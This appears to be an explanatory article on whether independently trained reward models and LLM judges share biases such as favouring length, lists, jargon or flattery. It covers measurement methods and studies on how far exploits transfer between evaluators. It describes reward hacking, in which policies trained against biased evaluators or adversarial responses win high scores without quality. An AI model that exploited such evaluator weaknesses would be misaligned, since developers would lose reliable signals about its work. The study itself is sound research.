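# Biases shared by independently trained reward models and LLM judges

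## What reward models and LLM judges are, and when a bias counts as shared

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that score text in place of people. Developers train a reward model on recorded choices between pairs of answers so that it gives any answer a single numerical score. An LLM judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. Developers use both to train chatbots, pick among draft outputs and rank finished systems, because having people read everything would be too slow and expensive.

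Some of the mistakes evaluators make are systematic. They often overrate answers that are longer, bulleted, confident or flattering, and the same biases appear in evaluators from different companies. Checking one evaluator with another catches much of what the first missed if their errors are unrelated, but adds little if their errors coincide.

Suppose someone asks why thunder comes after lightning. Two sentences are enough:

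Light travels nearly a million times faster than sound, so the flash reaches you almost at once. The thunder follows about three seconds later for every kilometre between you and the strike.

Here is a rewrite of the same answer:

> There are several important factors to consider here:
> - Speed of light: Light travels extremely fast, nearly a million times faster than sound, so the flash reaches you almost at once.
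> - Speed of sound: Sound, by comparison, travels a great deal more slowly than light does.
> - Distance: The thunder follows about three seconds later for every kilometre between you and the strike.
>
> Taken together, these factors explain why you see the flash before you hear the thunder.

The rewrite is more than twice as long as the plain answer but adds no facts. Length and list formatting are surface features, which a writer can change without changing the substance. An evaluator that scores the rewrite higher is biased if neither the quality of the text nor careful human judgement supports that preference. Human judgement matters here because some readers find lists easier to scan, and a reward model that accurately reflects their taste has made no error.

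### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. To turn such labels into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, leaves a formula that depends only on the gap between the two scores:

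P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a model that produces these scores. Developers take an existing language model, the base model, and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training then adjusts the whole network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, where r is the score. If a rater chose the plain thunder answer over the padded one, the loss on that pair is 1.31 when the network scores the plain answer 1 point lower and 0.31 when it scores it 1 point higher.

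The label doesn't record why the rater chose a response. The rater may have liked the plain answer for its clarity or its brevity, or may have clicked at random, and the loss is the same in each case. The reward model can therefore reduce the loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses across the dataset, even one unrelated to quality.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all of them, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change the fit. So a 4.2 from one reward model can't be compared directly with a 4.2 from another. To compare reward models, researchers have to look at which response each one ranks higher, or first put the scores on a common scale.

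### How an LLM judge differs

An LLM judge needs only instructions and no preference pairs of its own. A widely copied prompt comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. It contains the question, both answers, and instructions to be impartial, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the length and order of the answers, but whether the model complies has to be tested.

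*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function that maps a query and one response to a real number, and a pairwise judge as one that maps a query and two responses to a choice. Because both responses appear in the judge's prompt, swapping their order can change the choice. To guard against this, Eisenstein and colleagues ran Google's PaLM-2 as a judge on both orders, sampled eight outputs for each and took the majority.

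The line between reward models and LLM judges is getting harder to draw. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training process without conventional reward models. For tasks that no simple program can check, the model being trained also grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. This evaluator learns from rewards and grades by generating text. It also shares its weights with the model whose work it grades, so the two are not independent.

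### What evaluators are for

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. A small λ lets the policy move far from the starting model if doing so raises the reward.

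Best-of-N is simpler and changes no weights. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. Eisenstein and colleagues saw much larger values under reinforcement learning.

The remaining use is evaluation, which turns the evaluator's choices into win rates between systems. A bias toward padding has different effects in each use. In evaluation, it can rank the wrong system first. In best-of-16 sampling, it favours the more padded drafts, but only among those the policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the policy itself, which may end up with a style that was rare in the original data. An exploit is an output or a way of writing that an evaluator scores well above its real quality.

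To test evaluators, Frick, Li and colleagues assembled 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. They added 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled responses and verifiable correctness labels, and checked which measurements track the quality of the policies that training produces. Accuracy on such a benchmark describes one evaluator at a time, so two evaluators that each reach 80% could share all of their errors or none.

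### What "independently trained" can mean

Two evaluators may differ only in random seed, or they may differ in base model, preference data, who or what labelled the data, or developer. Many published comparisons vary just one of these.

Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of the random seed on reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. Each copy had a different seed, which determined its initial weights and its sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. For summaries at the largest size, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new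 outputs, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time.

Reward models trained on separate data are less independent than they seem if they share a base model. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on non-overlapping preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the measured gap between the two models' scores may understate the problem because their base models had the same pretraining.

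The opposite design, which trains different base models on the same data, is common among studies of public reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, built on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. All four were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork reward data collection. If all four favour jargon, the shared dataset explains it at least as well as any general property of language models. The study also included LLM judges from three developers (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Where they share a bias with the reward models, the evidence for a wider pattern is stronger.

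Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared five reward models. Three came from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but had different base models, a deliberate choice that shows what the base model contributes. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same Llama 3.1 8B base as one of the Skywork models, so comparing those two comes close to isolating the effect of the training recipe. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, which differs from the rest in both architecture and training. Because four of the five share a pipeline or base model with another, the set provides a good deal fewer than five independent observations.

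Two teams could collect entirely separate prompts and responses but label both sets with the same reward model, such as ArmoRM. Their own reward models would then have learned from the same source of labels, which is easy to overlook. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of every label in the original release of the Skywork data. ArmoRM labeled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labeled 8,504, and people labeled the remaining 13,930, or 17%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels in their later version human preferences, which would be wrong for most of them if that version has a similar mix of sources.

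Even models from different companies may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models and found that one from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

A bias counts as shared when it recurs with the same sign in evaluators that differ in data, base model or developer. Evaluators that differ only in random seed don't qualify, and recurrence is stronger evidence when several of these factors differ at once. Fein and colleagues found a length effect in all five of their reward models, but it isn't a bias shared by all five, because the DeBERTa model rewarded verbosity while several newer ones penalised it. A bias that disappears or reverses with a new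 base model, dataset or training recipe is model-specific.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that evaluators "share biases" may mean that they favour the same feature, that they make mistakes on the same items, or that the same exploit works on all of them. None of these necessarily implies another.

To test whether evaluators favor the same feature, researchers show each one counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in only one surface feature. The thunder example changes both length and formatting, so it would need to be split up. Suppose two evaluators each prefer the padded version in 60 of 100 pairs where the plain version is better. They have the same bias to the same degree, but they could both be wrong on anywhere from 20 to 60 of the pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 36.

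Showing that evaluators err on the same items requires each evaluator's verdict on every item and trustworthy answers to check them against. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. This is strong evidence that the judges share errors, but almost no evidence about whether they share preferences in style, because the main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and involved no padded or bulleted responses.

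The right measure of shared error depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly. That works for multiple-choice questions with several wrong options. When an evaluator picks between two responses, only one choice is wrong, so two evaluators that both err must agree. The informative measure is then how often both err.

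Showing that evaluators share an exploit requires searching for outputs that one evaluator overrates, scoring them with a second evaluator that played no part in the search, and confirming with a separate measure of quality that the outputs are bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports such a test on strong reward models. Responses that repeated the prompt could score highly with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and responses without punctuation could score highly with Nemotron 340B. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron models. *HARVE* (2026) found similar unevenness with ready-made bad responses. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one GRM-family model did so only 21% of the time on a type of attack called hedge stripping.

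The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for cruder exploits. Their reward models often disagreed about which of sixteen drafts was best. But when the team trained a separate policy against each of five reward models, the share of answers containing a list rose to roughly half for three of the five, from about 8% in the preference data. Averaging the five scores did not prevent this. The five models had the same architecture and preference data and differed only in their seeds, so the result doesn't show whether evaluators with less in common could be exploited in the same way.

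## How a preference for a surface feature is measured and compared across models

The easiest way to look for a length bias is to score many responses with a reward model and correlate the scores with word counts. Fein and colleagues did this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found rank correlations of 0.37 for the Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter model and 0.27 for a Skywork model of the same size. These correlations don't establish a bias, because the longer responses may have deserved their higher scores. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of a response into desirability, which covers traits such as trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which depends on length. A raw correlation doesn't show whether a model is rewarding extra information or padding.

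Suppose a researcher tests whether a reward model prefers positive film reviews by comparing its mean scores for positive and negative ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison the naive estimator. If the negative reviews happen to contain more typos, the comparison can show a large effect of sentiment even when typos lower the model's scores and sentiment has no effect. A larger sample won't help, since the extra negative reviews will also have more typos.

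### Rewriting a response twice

The quantity of interest is an average treatment effect, the mean change in score when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed:

ATE = E[r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)]

Datasets rarely contain two versions of a response that differ only in the feature being studied, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the second version, with instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else." GPT-4o made other changes anyway. For instance, it nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature it was told to change. The original and its rewrite therefore also differ in that one is untidy human text and the other is tidier machine text.

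In one of the team's samples, most of the apparent effect of length came from tidier writing. The original was a short answer about video games that began in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". GPT-4o's longer version opened with a polished sentence, and the score from the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.117 to 0.155, an apparent length effect of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened its own longer version, the result still scored 0.147, so length accounted for only 0.007 between the two rewrites.

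RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. The original supplies the content, but its score drops out of the calculation:

- For a response without the feature, the effect is r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))).
- For a response with the feature, it is r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y)).

Averaging over all responses estimates the average treatment effect (ATE). Researchers can also average separately over the short answers they lengthened and the long answers they shortened, which is useful if the two effects might differ in size.

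Researchers tested RATE, the double-rewrite method, by measuring how much starting with a vowel changes a film review's score. The effect should be zero. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score was still −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, giving −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests a heavy penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, giving zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while RATE stayed close to it.

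The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it, and the reward must be the sum of one term for the feature and another for the side effects. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions, but the first looks doubtful. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded direct rewrites on a ten-point scale, and the grades averaged 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one. If a supposedly trimmed response keeps some of its padding, the two versions differ by less than they should and RATE will understate the effect.

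Across several public reward models, naive estimates of the length effect were much larger than RATE's corrected estimates. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation.

### Skew, miscalibration and the human rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites to build their counterfactual pairs. Write yᵢ⁺ for the version of response i with more of the feature and yᵢ⁻ for the version with less. Let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ equal 1 when most human raters preferred yᵢ⁺. Over N pairs:

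Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)] − hᵢ|

For an LLM judge that compares responses directly, its choice replaces the comparison of scores.

A reward model's skew toward a feature should be compared with how often people prefer that feature. A skew of 50% is neutral only if people have no preference either. The four reward models in the study preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 20.9%. The models' skew toward list formatting was 89.5%, but people chose the structured version about as often. On these prompts, the models were therefore biased toward jargon and had little or no bias toward lists.

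Miscalibration counts disagreements that cancel out when the evaluator's skew is compared with the human skew. Let a be the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers yᵢ⁺ and people prefer yᵢ⁻, and b the share in which these preferences are reversed. The evaluator's skew minus the human skew is a − b, whereas miscalibration is a + b. Disagreements cancelled in this way for flattery, where the reward models contradicted the human majority in 40.6% of pairs even though their skew was slightly below the human one.

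### Which numbers can be compared between evaluators

Raw score differences can't be compared directly across reward models. In the samples above, the reward model FsfairX gave the vowel reviews scores like −5.6, while ArmoRM scored all the printed length samples between 0.07 and 0.18. A difference of 0.04 is large for ArmoRM but would be negligible for FsfairX.

Scores from different reward models are hard to compare, partly because each model adds an arbitrary constant to its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the median or minimum score across several models is meaningless unless these constants match. To address this, they added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

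The scale of a reward model's scores also matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect on reinforcement learning as dividing the KL penalty by c. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore train different policies.

The sign of an effect, the skew and the win rate avoid both problems because they depend only on which response scores higher, but they discard magnitude. An evaluator that scores every padded response slightly higher has the same 100% skew as one that scores them all much higher. To keep the magnitude, Reber and colleagues report Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. This puts different reward models on a common scale, but only for a given set of responses, because the standard deviation depends on how much the scores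 in that set vary. If it is taken across prompts, the arbitrary constants also affect it.

Skew is also harder to measure for LLM judges that give grades, because they produce many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal grades in 67% of comparisons between similar candidates. The skew formula counts a tie as not preferring the feature, so a judge could lean toward long answers and still have a low skew. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to choose directly instead of grading each response cut ties from 60% to 4%. A difference in skew between two judges is therefore hard to interpret unless both used the same format.

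### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Correlations have a separate problem, which a small invented example makes clear. A reward model scores three responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Words in each response | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Explain the causes of the First World War | 210, 220, 230 | 8, 7, 6 |

The correlation between length and score is 0.92 across all six responses, but −1 within each prompt. Best-of-3 sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so it would pick the shortest answer for both prompts. Someone relying on the pooled correlation would expect it to pick the longest.

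The pooled correlation also depends on the arbitrary constants. Subtracting 5 from all three scores for the second prompt changes none of the reward model's choices but lowers the pooled correlation from 0.92 to −0.08.

Landesberg writes each score as S = μ + ε, where μ is the mean score for the prompt and ε is the response's deviation from it. Best-of-N selection depends only on ε. In a test with 5,000 prompts and four candidate responses to each, GPT-5's grades correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. About 74% of the variance in its grades was between prompts. Selecting responses by those grades captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. This experiment measured quality rather than a surface feature, but the same decomposition applies to length.

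Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models score 64 responses to each of 512 everyday instructions. The average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.316 when pooled and 0.103 within prompts. The Allen Institute's model had a within-prompt correlation of −0.06, whereas Fein and colleagues measured 0.37 on RewardBench 2, although the two figures come from different data and different correlation coefficients. A published method for removing length bias reduced the pooled average to 0.037 but left the within-prompt average at 0.116, slightly higher than before, so the method would have seemed successful if only the pooled correlation had been measured.

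Pooled comparisons still matter when, for example, developers filter a training set by score, because they are comparing responses to different prompts. The prompt-level part of the score carries useful information for this task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from a large pool. When they subtracted an estimate of each prompt's mean score before selecting, the rated helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

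Within-prompt correlation is the better guide to best-of-N, but it does not establish cause. The longer of two answers to the same question may also be more informative, so only counterfactual pairs can show that length itself raised the score.

### Measuring whether two evaluators make the same mistakes

To see whether two evaluators fail together, researchers mark each item on which an evaluator contradicts the human majority with a 1 and every other item with a 0, then correlate the two columns. The result is the φ coefficient:

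φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two error rates, and p_AB is the share of items on which both evaluators are wrong. Independent errors give a φ of 0, and identical errors give 1.

Here is another invented example. People prefer the plain version in 70 of 100 counterfactual pairs and the padded version in 30. Evaluators A and B each contradict people on 40 pairs, choosing padding in 35 where people wanted the plain version and the plain version in 5 where people wanted padding. Each therefore has a skew of 60%, twice the human rate. Both are wrong on 28 of the pairs. Independence predicts 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 pairs, so

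φ = (0.28 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.5

Evaluator C has the same skew as B and also makes 40 errors, but it shares only 16 of them with A, so the φ coefficient between A and C is 0. A and C favour padding equally strongly, but knowing where one errs doesn't help predict where the other will.

A shared bias raises φ somewhat, because it concentrates both evaluators' errors in the pairs where people prefer the plain version. If the errors were otherwise unrelated, A and C would both be wrong on about 17.5 of those 70 pairs (35 × 35 / 70) and on 0.8 of the other 30. The total of 18.3 gives a φ of about 0.1. The remaining 0.4 between A and B would need another explanation, such as questions that mislead both or a similar reaction to particular responses.

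Judges' errors can also overlap because some questions are hard. To estimate this effect, Kohli grouped items by how much human annotators disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The shuffled errors had an average φ of 0.06, compared with 0.39 for the nine judges' actual errors. Kohli used φ instead of Cohen's kappa because kappa mixes how common errors are with how strongly they coincide.

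The coefficient still depends partly on error rates. If one evaluator is wrong on 10% of items and another on 40%, φ can't exceed 0.41, even if the second is wrong on every item the first gets wrong. Comparing φ across pairs of evaluators works best when their accuracies are similar.

### Impure rewrites and small human samples

All these measurements assume that a counterfactual pair differs in one feature, but real pairs often differ in several. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer states that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version, meant to differ only in length, also mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol and specifies 30 minutes a day, so it contains more information and more jargon. *VoirDire* (2026) tests judges' responses to formatting and references with reused GPT-4 rewrites, which can also rephrase or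 expand the answer.

The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues published for removing list structure is word for word the same as their prompt for removing flattery. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the team used that prompt as printed, the less structured versions may have kept their lists.

Some features don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They checked for such cases by reading samples and avoided datasets where the feature was poorly defined.

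The rewriter's own style is harder to avoid. Both teams used GPT-4o as the rewriter, so they measured how evaluators react to padding or flattery as GPT-4o writes it. RATE removes the average effect of that style from the comparison, but not any interaction between the style and the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o as one of their judges, so it was choosing between two pieces of its own writing.

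The human baseline rests on little data. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs, then dropped ties and three-way splits, which left 85 to 98 pairs. Even with all 100 pairs, a skew of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Raters also often disagreed. For length, the published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 remaining pairs (16%). Raters choosing between the two versions at random would all agree on about 25%, although some of the split votes may include a vote for a tie. When the human majority is this uncertain, some of the measured miscalibration is noise in the labels.

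Noisy labels can also make evaluators appear to share errors. If two evaluators are always right but the human majority is wrong on 15% of pairs, both will appear to err on exactly those pairs, and φ will be 1. Even with perfect labels, a φ of 0.5 estimated from 100 pairs, as in the invented example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.67.

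## Length and list formatting

Researchers noticed the preference for length first. Lamparth and colleagues trace it to 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. Its summaries were longer than the starting model's, and people's preference for them shrank once the researchers controlled for length. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found that training with human feedback directly caused policies to write longer answers, which could inflate their benchmark scores.

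Newer tests give conflicting results on whether evaluators still favour longer responses. List formatting has been studied less, but nearly every evaluator tested either favours it or is neutral.

### A modest lean towards length

To test the effect of length, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o answer them, and used double rewriting to make a longer and a shorter version of each answer. On average, the four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

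That tendency is weak, given the margin of error of about ten percentage points for a single reward model. Averaging over four models narrows the margin only a little if they score the same pairs similarly, which is likely because they share their training data. The study's three LLM judges contradicted human preferences most often on length and vagueness.

### Padding a correct answer

Maths questions make the effect of length easier to isolate, because a correct answer stays correct however long the explanation is. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context but the same final answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

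Each reward model scored all three texts. The researchers counted how often it ranked the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it ranked the verbose correct solution above the same incorrect one. A reward model that ignored length would be equally accurate in both comparisons, but the accuracy of all five differed significantly between them.

The older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when that solution was concise, which is no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. Since the model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, the 83.7% accuracy comes almost entirely from picking the longer text.

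The four newer reward models, by contrast, became less accurate. The Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so padding the correct solution made it prefer the wrong one on a further quarter of the problems. The three Skywork models lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points.

Many readers would prefer the 171-word solution, so a lower score for the padded one isn't a mistake in itself. Fein and colleagues object only when verbosity alone leads a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one. By that standard, the newer models share a bias against length, across two developers and two families of base model.

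Llama had rewritten the padded solutions but not the other two texts, and it may have introduced small errors or a laboured style that a good reward model should mark down. That could account for some of the newer models' losses. It can't explain why DeBERTa moved in the opposite direction, because all five models scored the same texts.

### Whether the newer models overcorrect

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection by developers, who had curated training data to remove the preference for verbosity. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the curation. DeBERTa also differs from the newer models in architecture and other aspects of training, and the comparison includes no version of a newer model trained without the curation.

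More direct evidence comes from Bu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues. Bu's team tried two ways of making a reward model less sensitive to length. One balanced the lengths in its training data, and the other gave it separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response.

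### The same reward models on ordinary answers

The five reward models in the maths test also appear in the best-of-64 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which the responses were not padded. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The prompts included 807 GSM8K problems and the everyday instructions, which came from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

The first column of figures below shows how much accuracy changed when Fein and colleagues replaced the concise correct solution with the verbose one. The next two show the within-prompt correlations, and the last shows the pooled rank correlation on RewardBench 2.

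| Reward model | Padded GSM8K, change in accuracy | Natural GSM8K, within prompt | AlpacaEval, within prompt | RewardBench 2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.61 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 points | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 points | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 points | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.30 |
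| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 points | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.47 |

Only DeBERTa's length effect has the same sign in every column. The Skywork models give lower scores to padded maths answers but slightly higher scores to longer answers on AlpacaEval. The Allen Institute's model tends to give longer answers lower scores in both of those tests, but its pooled correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 is clearly positive.

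Even the small AlpacaEval correlations between length and score affect response length under best-of-64 sampling, which keeps only the top response. A correlation of 0.134 means that length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores within a prompt. But if scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 64 scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response will on average be 0.134 × 2.3 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations longer than a typical one. With the Allen Institute's model, it will be about 0.14 standard deviations shorter, so using these two reward models to select responses from the same policy would shift length in opposite directions.

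### Why the sign depends on the test

Part of the difference comes from the questions. A word problem has one answer, and once the working is clear, further explanation adds little. An instruction such as "suggest some activities for a rainy day" has many possible answers, so a longer response may contain more ideas. A reward model that scored only useful content could therefore give lower scores to padded solutions to word problems and higher scores to longer responses to open-ended instructions.

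The measured effect of length also depends on the range of lengths tested. Lamparth and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary reward model's score rises with length at first, then flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. The concise GSM8K solutions, at 171 words, were already past that point before padding. A single model could therefore reward lengthening an answer from 30 words to 100 and penalise lengthening it from 170 to 480. A correlation coefficient reduces such a curve to one number, whose sign depends on how long most of the responses are.

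The two GSM8K columns differ even though the type of question is the same. Among natural attempts, the four newer models have correlations close to zero, between −0.024 and +0.030, but padding lowers their accuracy by up to 25 points. A deliberate rewrite adds only verbiage, while a natural attempt can be longer because it shows more of the working or because a small model went wrong and kept generating text. Those two causes would push the correlation in opposite directions.

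The RewardBench 2 column is the least informative about length itself because it is pooled. A reader who saw only that column would conclude that all five reward models favour long answers.

Whether Skywork reward models are biased towards length depends on the kind of prompt and how the response is lengthened. They slightly favor longer AlpacaEval responses from a small Llama model, but they don't favor padded solutions to word problems.

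### When length carries information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates desirability from information mass, which suggests another explanation for much of the evidence for length bias. If longer answers usually contain more information, an evaluator that rewards information will also appear to reward length, and removing that preference would remove something people want. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether evaluators prefer a longer answer when the extra text adds content, but are indifferent to padding or penalize it.

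Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both halves of this check on five LLM judges. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length, and the correct verdict was a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut short. On the second set, all five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs, as expected if the reply is right.

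The judges differed on the expanded answers. Soumik scores each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so zero is neutral. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which fits a judge that rewards content and ignores or dislikes filler. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44.

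With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each score could be as large as 0.28. The small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude are therefore consistent with no preference, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be explained by chance. The truncation test was also easy, since a judge could reject a truncated text because its abrupt ending looks broken, without considering how much information it contains.

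The extra information in longer answers could explain why Llama and Gemini favored them, if the expansions contained new facts, as one of the longer answers printed by Bharadwaj and colleagues did. It can't explain why DeBERTa, which couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, still chose the verbose one five times out of six. Information explains much of the correlation between length and score in natural text, but some evaluators also have a preference for length that it doesn't explain.

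### LLM judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, however, found almost no preference for longer answers in a much larger set of judges. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The highest correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They contrast this with the substantial length effects reported in 2023, but limit the finding to the single judging prompt they used.

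A near-zero correlation between a judge's preferences and answer length doesn't show that the judge ignores length. The MT-Bench answers came from different chat models and could differ in content as well as length. If the longer answer in a pair tends to say more, a judge with no length bias should favour it somewhat, so a judge with zero correlation may be penalising longer answers.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. If length and verdict were unrelated, chance would produce correlations averaging about 0.016 in absolute size over 2,391 pairs, but the 21 judges' correlations average 0.003. The judges partly agree with one another, so their chance fluctuations would be similar, but that doesn't readily explain why all 21 correlations are so close to zero. The calculation may have cancelled out a real effect, for example by combining the two orders in which each judge saw a pair.

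All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, which allows a direct comparison:

| Judge | Expanded answers, score from −1 to +1 | MT-Bench, correlation with length | Markdown over plain prose, score from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | +0.10 |
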